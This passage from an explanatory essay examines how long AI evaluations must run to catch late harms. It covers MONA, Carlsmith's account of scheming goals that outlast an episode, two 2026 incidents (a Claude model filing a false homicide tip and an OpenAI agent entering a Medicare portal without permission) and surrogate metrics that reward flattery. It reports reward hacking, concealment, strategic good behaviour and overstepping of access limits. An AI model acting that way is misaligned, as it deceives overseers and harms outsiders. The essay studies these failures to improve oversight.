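| MONA, learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

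The third agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have had too little practice. This also makes its clean record weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the simple task is unlikely to manage the more complicated one of blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. A full-length run would show whether learned forecasts can keep both the safety and the performance.

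### Judging the process or the outcome

MONA grew out of earlier proposals by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and out of a debate about whether AI systems should get process-based feedback, which judges the steps a system takes, or outcome-based feedback, which judges the results. Christiano's example is an AI that writes software for a business. The business can evaluate the code without running it, by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions. Or it can run the code, measure how it performs and see what users say in the first hour.

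Surveys and later studies find weaknesses in both outcome-based and step-by-step feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that scoring only the final state leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. For example, an agent might call a search tool and then guess the answer without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes step-by-step feedback as more frequent and perhaps harder to exploit, but warns that models can learn to game it too. Step-by-step feedback alone also doesn't make training myopic. In the MONA experiments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received a reward for each step and still hacked, because later rewards counted as well.

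Christiano argues that businesses will often train AI systems on outcomes because this works better. For example, running an engineer's code is an extremely useful way to evaluate it, especially when the engineer knows more than the person checking. But training on outcomes also rewards a system for hiding evidence of problems if it can. If the business discovers the concealment months later and trains the system on these cases, the system may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only concealment that people eventually discover. Although the business only wanted good code today, the second lesson would give the system a reason to care about events months away.

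One objection is that companies using the system would take concealment seriously because it would hurt them. Christiano agrees that companies would notice many problems, but he worries that they would respond by retraining on each discovered case, which is quick and makes the visible problem disappear.

In a separate exchange with Christiano, Ngo gave reasons for more optimism about which motives carry over from short tasks to long ones. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over a year, so Ngo doubts that a system would carry over a motive that narrow. A general motive to follow instructions seems more likely to carry over, because the system practices it on every kind of task. That motive also does not favor whatever is easy to measure.

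Christiano replied that the same training also fits another general motive, which is to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two motives can produce identical behavior on short tasks. Ngo accepted that Christiano's motive was more plausible than the narrow version, but expected instructions to matter more, because early in training a system has instructions to respond to, has little information about its raters, and isn't yet good at fooling them.

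Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about evidence that arrives late. Ngo pointed out that society can study a deployed system for years, with far more effort than developers can spend on any one training example. A system that has never trained on such studies has not practiced gaming them. Christiano expected developers to look for systems that also do well on these later measures, and thought that collecting 10,000 records of year-long plans for training was realistic.

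Neither of them had experiments that could settle the question, but their disagreement matters in practice to anyone who lengthens an evaluation window. A developer who discovers harm after six months can withdraw the system or use the case as training data. Training on the case makes the six-month check less independent, so a good result on it next time is weaker evidence. Keeping some late measures out of training preserves their value, though developers who repeatedly discard systems that fail them are still selecting for systems that pass.

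### Goals that reach beyond an episode

A system's goals may also differ from what its training rewards. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes goals that concern only the current episode from goals that extend beyond it. The "incentivized episode" is the period whose results training directly pressures a model to care about, and it can be longer than what developers call an episode. If a company rewarded a chatbot during training when users came back the next day, the incentivized episode would extend into that day, even though each conversation lasted only minutes.

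An agent whose goal stays within the episode might want a high score on its current task, while an agent with a beyond-episode goal might care about a company's profits next year or about its own influence after training.

A model trained on short episodes could still develop goals that extend beyond them. Training changes a model according to how it behaves during the episode, so two goals that lead to the same behavior there earn the same reward. Similarly, language models train on predicting the next word but gain a good deal of knowledge about how events unfold over years.

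Carlsmith describes two ways a longer-range goal could arise. First, it may develop for reasons unrelated to scoring well in training. Developers may even want such a goal. For example, they use short conversations to train a chatbot to be harmless, but they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Second, training may select the goal because it leads to high scores. A model that wants something in the distant future may work out that doing well now will prevent developers from changing what it wants. Very many long-range goals would give a model this reason to do well, whereas few short-range goals would motivate equally good performance.

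Carlsmith thinks longer episodes and training for long tasks make beyond-episode goals more likely, and companies have commercial reasons to use both. A short optimization horizon may therefore reduce the risk without eliminating it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge about MONA. An agent could still reason during a task that an action now would help it achieve something later, even though training never rewarded it for thinking that far ahead.

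But a system can do long-range work without long-range goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within about a year and repeatedly asks an AI for the next step. The AI cares only about the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions without being able to invent them, the AI does best by suggesting steps that lead toward the goal. MONA relies on the same difference between recognizing a good step and finding one. If the person judges badly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good and fail, which is less dangerous than plans for taking control. He also lists reasons for doubt: some important tasks may be too hard to check, developers may be unable to control which goals a model acquires, and other developers may get better results by training for the long term directly.

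### Good conduct before the window closes

If a system might have beyond-episode goals, an evaluator can learn less from its good behavior. According to the abstract quoted on the page for Hear This Idea's *Joe Carlsmith on Scheming AI*, a very wide variety of goals could motivate a system to perform well in training if doing so is a good way to gain power later. If such a system expected the evaluation to end, its good behavior until then would be little evidence of what it would do afterward.

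Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a harmful long-range goal, and that a system without one passes each test 99% of the time. The table shows how likely the evaluator should still consider the harmful goal after the system passes, depending on how often a system with that goal would pass. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the tests are independent.

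| Pass rate with a harmful goal | Chance of a harmful goal after 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% |
| 98% | 9.9% | 9.1% |

Ten passed tests are almost enough to rule out a harmful goal that often shows in behavior. But if the system behaves well because it expects the tests to end, ten passes barely change the estimated probability that it has a harmful goal, and more tests of a similar kind would add little.

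The table does not show how likely such goals are in the first place. Christiano has called the idea that training could produce them speculative but plausible, and guessed a 25% chance that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes. Critics reply that nobody understands well enough which goals training tends to produce, and that developers might be able to discourage long-range ones. If they are right, the starting figure could be far below 10%, but to establish that, the evaluator would need evidence about how training shapes goals, not more passed tests of the same kind.

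## Deployment monitoring and harms found after the session

Developers sometimes discover what a model did only long after the session ended, and the people affected may learn of it even later. The detection delay is the time between an event and the developer noticing it, and the disclosure delay is the time from then until the developer tells the people affected. Two incidents in 2026 had almost the same total delay but different detection and disclosure delays. Both happened while a company was training or testing models internally, but the models could reach real websites, so their actions affected outsiders.

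### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and wrote that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", but the website did not describe the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

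Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar cases and rates their real-world impact as minimal. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also changing its training.

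The impact was small partly because the tip was labeled as spam, which officials did not explain. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a real case. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome will therefore judge the behavior more kindly than one who looks at what the model did, no matter how long they both wait.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

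OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The review followed another incident, in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare incident nine days after the email arrived.

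OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. The incident still led the government to set up a taskforce and its agencies to carry out a rapid review, and it strengthened the case for an AI safety law planned for 2027. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and said it should have handled its response better.

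### Similar totals, different delays

The table uses local dates and counts the days between one step and the next.

| | Philadelphia | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | July 18 | June 19 |
| Developer found it | September 28 (72 days) | By August 12 (54 days) |
| Developer told the agency | October 7 (9 days) | September 10 (29 days) |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

OpenAI found the breach no later than August 12, so it may have been slightly faster to detect it, and slightly slower to disclose it, than the table shows.

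Detection took up almost 90% of the delay in Philadelphia. If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding the tip, the police would still have learned about it ten weeks late. OpenAI found its incident sooner but then took about three times as long as Anthropic to report it. Better monitoring would have helped most in the Philadelphia case, while in OpenAI's case an earlier email would also have saved several weeks.

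OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Reporting too early may raise a false alarm, but Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and someone else could have exploited it in the meantime. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

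Both problems were already present during the runs, though they were found later. The tip was false when the model sent it, and the agent had no permission to enter the portal. Someone who read the records immediately afterwards could have spotted the problem in each case, so a longer evaluation window helped only by giving people another chance to look. In the companionship trials, by contrast, researchers had to wait weeks for the effects to appear.

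Reviewing past behavior also requires records. OpenAI could search its June runs in August because it had kept them, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with users for only a limited time. Keeping them longer would make it easier to detect problems later but would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

Average detection times probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Harm to users can be even harder to find because, as Sharma and colleagues noted about Claude, people may never return to the conversation to report it.

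### Safeguards in long conversations

An evaluator can also stop too early within a single conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. A test that grades only the first reply would miss this failure, so the evaluation window here is better measured in turns than in days.

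In October 2025, OpenAI tested its latest models on long conversations it had chosen because failures seemed especially likely, and published an estimate that the models were more than 95% reliable. Around the same time, a Stanford team found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Both findings can be true, because replies that are each acceptable can add up to a harmful pattern.

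It is also easy to mistake a longer conversation for a weaker safeguard. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's replies break its rules, no matter how long the conversation has lasted, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then

5 replies: 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.5%

100 replies: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%.

The safeguard may be equally strong throughout a long conversation but have more opportunities to fail. To find out whether it weakens, researchers would need to send the same kind of message early in some conversations and late in others, then compare the failure rates. OpenAI's 95% figure cannot settle this by itself, especially because the company deliberately chose difficult conversations.

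### Utah's schedule for an AI that prescribes

A company that monitors a deployed system has to decide how many cases people will check and when. Utah's pilot of an AI system from the company Nolla Health, which began on October 5, 2026, has an unusually clear schedule. The AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

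| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the fact |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. In the next stage, a patient may already be using the wrong treatment by the time the physician notices. Once the weekly samples begin, most mistakes will go unseen unless a patient complains, and the samples mainly help estimate how common mistakes are.

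How quickly a sample reveals a problem depends on its size. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, makes a serious mistake with one in 200, and a physician checks 20 cases at random. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a week's sample contains a mistake is about

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%,

so the physician would need 10 or 11 weeks on average to find the first one. By then, about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. If the physician checked 100 cases a week, the average wait would be two to three weeks.

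### What 500 patients without harm can rule out

Suppose that the pilot reaches its 500th patient and nobody has found any harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If each patient has the same independent probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm in 500 patients is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with this result, we set the chance to 5%:

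(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

If a pilot records no harm in 500 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.6%, because at any higher rate a pilot of that size would record no harm less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.6%, about 60 of the next 10,000 patients would be harmed. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, so it is 3% after the first 100. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without harm.

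If a physician corrects the AI's prescriptions before the first 100 patients get them, the absence of harm among those patients partly reflects the physician's skill. Only the other 400 patients then show how safe the AI's own decisions are, and the bound rises to about 0.75%. The evaluator can still use all 500 by counting the AI's wrong decisions, including those the physician corrected, instead of counting harmed patients.

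The bound also applies only to patients similar to those observed. If the first 500 have mild acne and no other conditions, we learn little about people with more complicated medical histories.

### Harms that surface after the check

This calculation assumes that the reviewer would find every harm, but some may not have appeared yet. A cream can irritate the skin within days, but it may take weeks to tell that a treatment isn't working.

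Suppose that half of all harms surface within six weeks, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that a harm that has not surfaced yet is equally likely to do so in any coming week, no matter how long it has already been hidden. The share that surfaces within t weeks is then

1 − 2^(−t/6).

After two weeks, this gives 1 − 2^(−1/3) = 0.21, so a check then would find only about 21% of the harms. The table also shows how this changes the upper bound if the reviewer checks 500 patients, each at the given time after treatment, and finds no harm.

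| Time of check | Harms that have surfaced | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 21% | 2.9% |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 1.2% |
| 12 weeks | 75% | 0.8% |
| 26 weeks | 95% | 0.6% |

Each bound is 0.6% divided by the share of harms that have surfaced. After two weeks, the same clean record is compatible with a rate of harm nearly five times as high as the simple calculation gives. Checking more patients can compensate only if some harms surface early. If a side effect never appears before the third week, a check after two weeks will miss it however many patients are checked.

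This matters when the schedule for loosening oversight depends on patient numbers. Suppose the pilot is popular and treats its first 500 patients at a steady rate over two weeks. The last of them would have just received their prescriptions when the weekly samples began, and only about 11% of the harms among all 500 would have surfaced. If the same 500 patients arrived over a year, they would provide much stronger evidence. A regulator can avoid this problem by also requiring a minimum time before oversight loosens, long enough for the slower harms to appear.

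### What Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must set up and document monitoring that is proportionate to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

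The monitoring period therefore lasts as long as the system does, but Article 72 doesn't specify how many cases to check or how long to follow each one. A plan to review 500 cases after two weeks could look thorough and still miss most slow harms. A regulator reading such a plan should ask how soon the expected harms would appear and what rate of harm the review could rule out if it found none.

Article 72 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice providers will have to comply with it from those dates.

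Article 73 governs disclosure and generally requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other severe incidents. A provider that hasn't finished investigating can send an incomplete report by the deadline and add the details later. Anthropic's 9 days would have met a 15-day limit, but OpenAI's 29 would not. Since the limit doesn't count the time before the provider becomes aware of the incident, a company that takes 72 days to notice one can still report on time.

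These rules probably would not have covered either incident, even if it had happened in Europe. The models were not operating as high-risk products on the market, and the Act limits "serious incidents" to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports also go to the authorities that supervise the market, so a police department or health agency could still depend on the company to tell it directly.

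## Estimating late outcomes from early signals and forecasts

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant this month cannot wait a year to see which one leaves users better off. They can estimate the answer by using earlier users' records to learn which early measurements tend to go with good results later, or they can ask people or AI systems for a forecast. RLHS used a simulated outcome for the same purpose. The developer usually can't tell at the time whether the estimate is right.

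### From early measurements to a predicted outcome

Doctors have long used surrogates, such as the size of a tumor in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. In the new experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and have early measurements, but the late outcome has not happened yet. In an older dataset, they have the same early measurements and the late outcome, and they don't need to know who received what. The method has three steps:

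1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from background characteristics such as age.
2. Use this model to predict the late outcome of each person in the new experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average in the treated group.

If the model is linear, this amounts to a short calculation. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, each mathematics point goes with a 0.5-point rise in the graduation rate, and each reading point with a 1-point rise. (The figures are invented.) The predicted effect on graduation is then

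4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** once we account for background characteristics, the treated and untreated groups would have had the same results without the treatment. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome. If smaller classes also improve social skills that the tests miss, this assumption fails.
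- **Comparability:** people with the same early measurements and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the older data as in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone are not enough to test these assumptions. Researchers can ensure that the first holds by randomizing, but they have to argue for the other two.

Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause may drive both the early and the late results. For example, people with more free time may use a service more this week and also stay with it longer. The index would then overestimate how much increasing this week's use improves retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for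 such hidden causes.

### Nine years of job-training results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial began in the late 1980s, and researchers followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 in the control group. Over the nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

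Athey and colleagues set aside the late results for Riverside and tried to estimate this figure from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The dataset that served as the older one came from the same period and consisted of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue. All figures are in percentage points.

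| Data available | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 36 quarters | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After a year and a half, the average effect so far was nearly twice the nine-year average, because the program's benefit later faded. The index was only 0.3 points off the nine-year average. In the other counties, people who found a job early were more likely to be working years later, but many had lost that job by then, and the model accounted for this. It was about as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

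With only one quarter of data, though, the index was badly wrong. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, so an evaluator would have been very sure that the program hardly worked. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for false assumptions.

Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions because they had the late results. Among people with similar records in the first quarter, those in the program had a nine-year employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than those outside it, so most of the effect did not show up in the first-quarter records. When the comparison used six quarters of records, the difference was 0.4 points, which is compatible with zero.

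The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of data. Employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with similar records. This gap had little effect on the estimate, probably because much of it was the same in the treated and untreated groups and canceled out when the researchers subtracted one group's result from the other's.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched known long-term results. This is sensible for job training, where programs have similar aims and the same records remain useful for decades. It will be harder for AI assistants, because if an index takes two years to test, developers will have replaced the models it was built on by the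 time the test ends.

### Heart drugs that removed the warning sign

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues describe these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death and say that doctors often treated them with drugs (*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, 1991). Fewer extra beats therefore looked like a reasonable surrogate for fewer deaths.

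The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if the drug had already suppressed their extra heartbeats. An evaluator who looked only at heartbeats would have called the drugs a success before the main trial began.

After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators ended treatment with both drugs early.

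A damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death. If that were the whole explanation, suppressing the beats would not have changed the number of deaths. The extra deaths mean that the drugs also did harm in some other way, which violates surrogacy. Nobody knew the mechanism when the trial ended.

The researchers found the danger because they counted deaths. An index that included more measurements might still have missed it, since fainting, nonfatal rhythm problems and several other complications were about equally common in the two groups.

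*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too readily to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. The trial had enrolled an unusually high-risk group. Bad results, like good ones, can fail to carry over to cases that aren't comparable.

### A flattering model with a good predicted outcome

The same failure could happen with an AI assistant. Suppose a company has data on earlier assistants in which each extra point of user satisfaction went with +2 in benefit a year later. A new, more flattering model raises satisfaction by 0.5 points, but it also makes users overconfident, which costs them 3 however satisfied they are. (Again, the numbers are invented.) An index based only on satisfaction gives

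predicted effect = 0.5 × 2 = +1,

but the true effect includes the direct harm:

true effect = 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2.

The company would launch a model that leaves its users worse off. Testing the model on more people would only make the company more confident in the +1, because the error is not random. Any direct loss greater than 1 would make the model harmful overall. With a loss of 0.8, the model would still help users, but only a fifth as much as the index predicted.

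The company could correct the estimate by measuring the overconfidence. Suppose it gives users a short test of how well they judge their own decisions, and the flattering model lowers their scores by 1.5 points. If each point on this test goes with +2 in later benefit among equally satisfied users, the new index gives

0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −2,

which is correct. But someone has to think of the test, and the older data have to include it. If the earlier assistants rarely flattered anyone, those data may also contain too few overconfident users to show what overconfidence costs.

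Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks will overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error. They compare this to using several exams instead of one, so that a school has less to gain from teaching to a particular test.

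### Why training on a surrogate tends to break it

If the company trains its next model to raise satisfaction, the problem gets worse, because training favors whatever raises satisfaction most easily. Suppose better answers bring +3 in later benefit for each point of satisfaction they add, while flattery brings −4 per point, as it did in the last example. In the older data, flattery accounted for one-seventh of the variation in satisfaction. The average benefit per point was therefore

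6/7 × 3 + 1/7 × (−4) = +2,

which is the figure the company's index uses. The table shows what happens as more of the improvement comes from flattery.

| Share of the gain from flattery | Predicted benefit per point | True benefit per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | +2 | +2 |
| 3/7 | +2 | 0 |
| 5/7 | +2 | −2 |
| All | +2 | −4 |

The index was accurate for the earlier assistants, but if a model learns flattery more easily than better answers, training pushes it toward flattery. Satisfaction and the total predicted benefit then keep rising while users become worse off. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, which contributed to the sycophantic update of April 2025, is an example of a useful measure that became less reliable under training.

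People can make a surrogate unreliable in the same way without any machine learning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, where one participant described "metric gaming". For example, use of an app on day 7 might have predicted use on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 use by sending a notification every seven days, but the additional users would be responding to the notification, so day-7 use might no longer predict day-60 use.

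A developer can slow this process by refitting the index with late outcomes from recent models and by keeping some early measurements out of training. If satisfaction rises during training but scores on a test the developer never trained on get worse, the index probably no longer predicts late outcomes.

### How often early and late results disagree

Most participants in the workshop thought that a change rarely has one effect early and the opposite effect later. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which a decision after two weeks would have matched a decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of the same measure.

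But reversals do occur, and changes to the quality of content are one of the main sources:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality criteria from its ranking for a random group of users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
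| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

These exceptions matter for AI assistants because flattery is also a change in quality that people may enjoy at first. Sigerson and colleagues say chatbots may have a similar problem when a company changes the model or its system prompt, but they report no chatbot experiments.

The reassuring figures measure business outcomes, not whether users are better off. Two months is also a short period. Platforms usually stop an experiment when the early results are clearly bad, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

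The surrogate index assumes that early measurements capture everything the treatment does. A permanent change to an assistant can violate this assumption because users keep talking to the assistant after the company has taken its measurements. If each month of use adds a little harm, data from the first week cannot capture all of it.

Some results are encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers used a surrogate index to decide how to target customers, then compared its estimates with those based on actual revenue over 18 months. With more than one month of data, the two were indistinguishable. A policy that aimed only to raise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice.

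Results based only on observational data have been less reliable. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which observational methods often gave biased estimates of advertising's long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. They conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even one such experiment can show a company whether its index predicted the result.

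### Learning while the outcome is pending

Sometimes parts of a late outcome can be observed early, and a system can learn from each part as it arrives. Spotify has to recommend new podcasts before anyone knows which ones will keep their listeners. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) measured a show's success by how many days a person listened to it in the 59 days after discovering it. If Spotify waited for this figure, it would have almost nothing to guide its recommendations of new shows for two months.

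The title refers to the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while still playing. In this case, each podcast is a machine that takes two months to pay out. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It learns from older shows how listening in the first days relates to listening later.
2. Every day, it updates its estimate for each new show, using all the listening so far. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is.
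3. For each recommendation, it draws a random value from the range it considers plausible for each show and picks the show with the highest value. This method, Thompson sampling, gives uncertain shows a chance and gradually drops those that are probably worse.

A simplified example shows how the update works. Suppose older shows averaged 4 days of listening in total, including 1.5 in the first week, and each additional day in the first week went with 2 more in total. Listeners to a new show average 2 days in the first week. If the algorithm took this at face value, it would predict

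4 + 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 5 days.

With few listeners, however, the high average may be luck. Suppose the variance between shows' true first-week averages is 0.25 and the variance between individual listeners is 2.5. With 10 listeners, the algorithm gives the new evidence a weight of

0.25 / (0.25 + 2.5/10) = 0.5,

so it predicts 4.5 days. With 1,000 listeners the weight is 0.99, and the prediction is very close to 5.

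McDonald and colleagues used real listening records to learn these relationships from 200 older shows and test the algorithm on 200 newer ones. Eight days of data explained half of the variation in how well shows kept their listeners, and a month of data explained 95%.

They compared their algorithm with one that waited for the full result and one that considered only whether people listened again the day after discovering a show. The algorithm that waited did badly for the first 60 days. The next-day algorithm did about as well as the new method for a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that did well the next day but less well over two months. The new method came close to a hypothetical algorithm that received all 59 days of data at once.

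In a second *Impatient Bandits* paper, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a mathematical analysis and a trial on Spotify. They report large benefits from using the partial data, and Spotify now uses the idea in its recommender system. When they started the algorithm without any knowledge of older shows, it did only about as well as one that waited for the complete data, so most of the advantage came from what it had learned from those shows.

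This dependence on the past creates the same risk as using a surrogate index. If producers started designing podcasts to attract listeners for exactly one week, the early data would mislead the algorithm. But the real outcome is available after two months and corrects the estimate for each show, whereas a company that relies on a surrogate index may never measure the late outcome.

An AI company could use a similar method by asking some users short questions over several months. It could drop a version of its assistant when the early answers looked bad and keep updating its estimates for the others. It would need a better target than Spotify's, because returning to an assistant every day is weak evidence that a user benefits from it.

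### Forecasting what a model will do to its users

When no suitable past data exist, an evaluator can ask for a forecast. MONA's overseer also relies on forecasts, so better forecasters could improve training as well as evaluation. AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot in 2026.

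The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.)

The Metaculus questions covered events from May to August 2026, so the forecasts were made at most about four months ahead. In the previous season, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. These results show that AI systems can predict public events over weeks or months, but not how well they can predict users' well-being in three years.

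An evaluator also needs conditional forecasts, because deciding whether to launch a model requires predicting what will happen if the company launches it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

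Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the causal effect of an action. Suppose a company launches only models that did well in its private tests. A forecaster could then correctly say that users will probably be fine if the company launches model A, because a launch would be a sign that the tests went well. But the evaluator wants to know whether the launch itself would help or harm users.

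Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Alexander describes a project at the institute that avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs. This could show whether AI systems can tell causes from mere signs, though a game is much simpler than a person's life.

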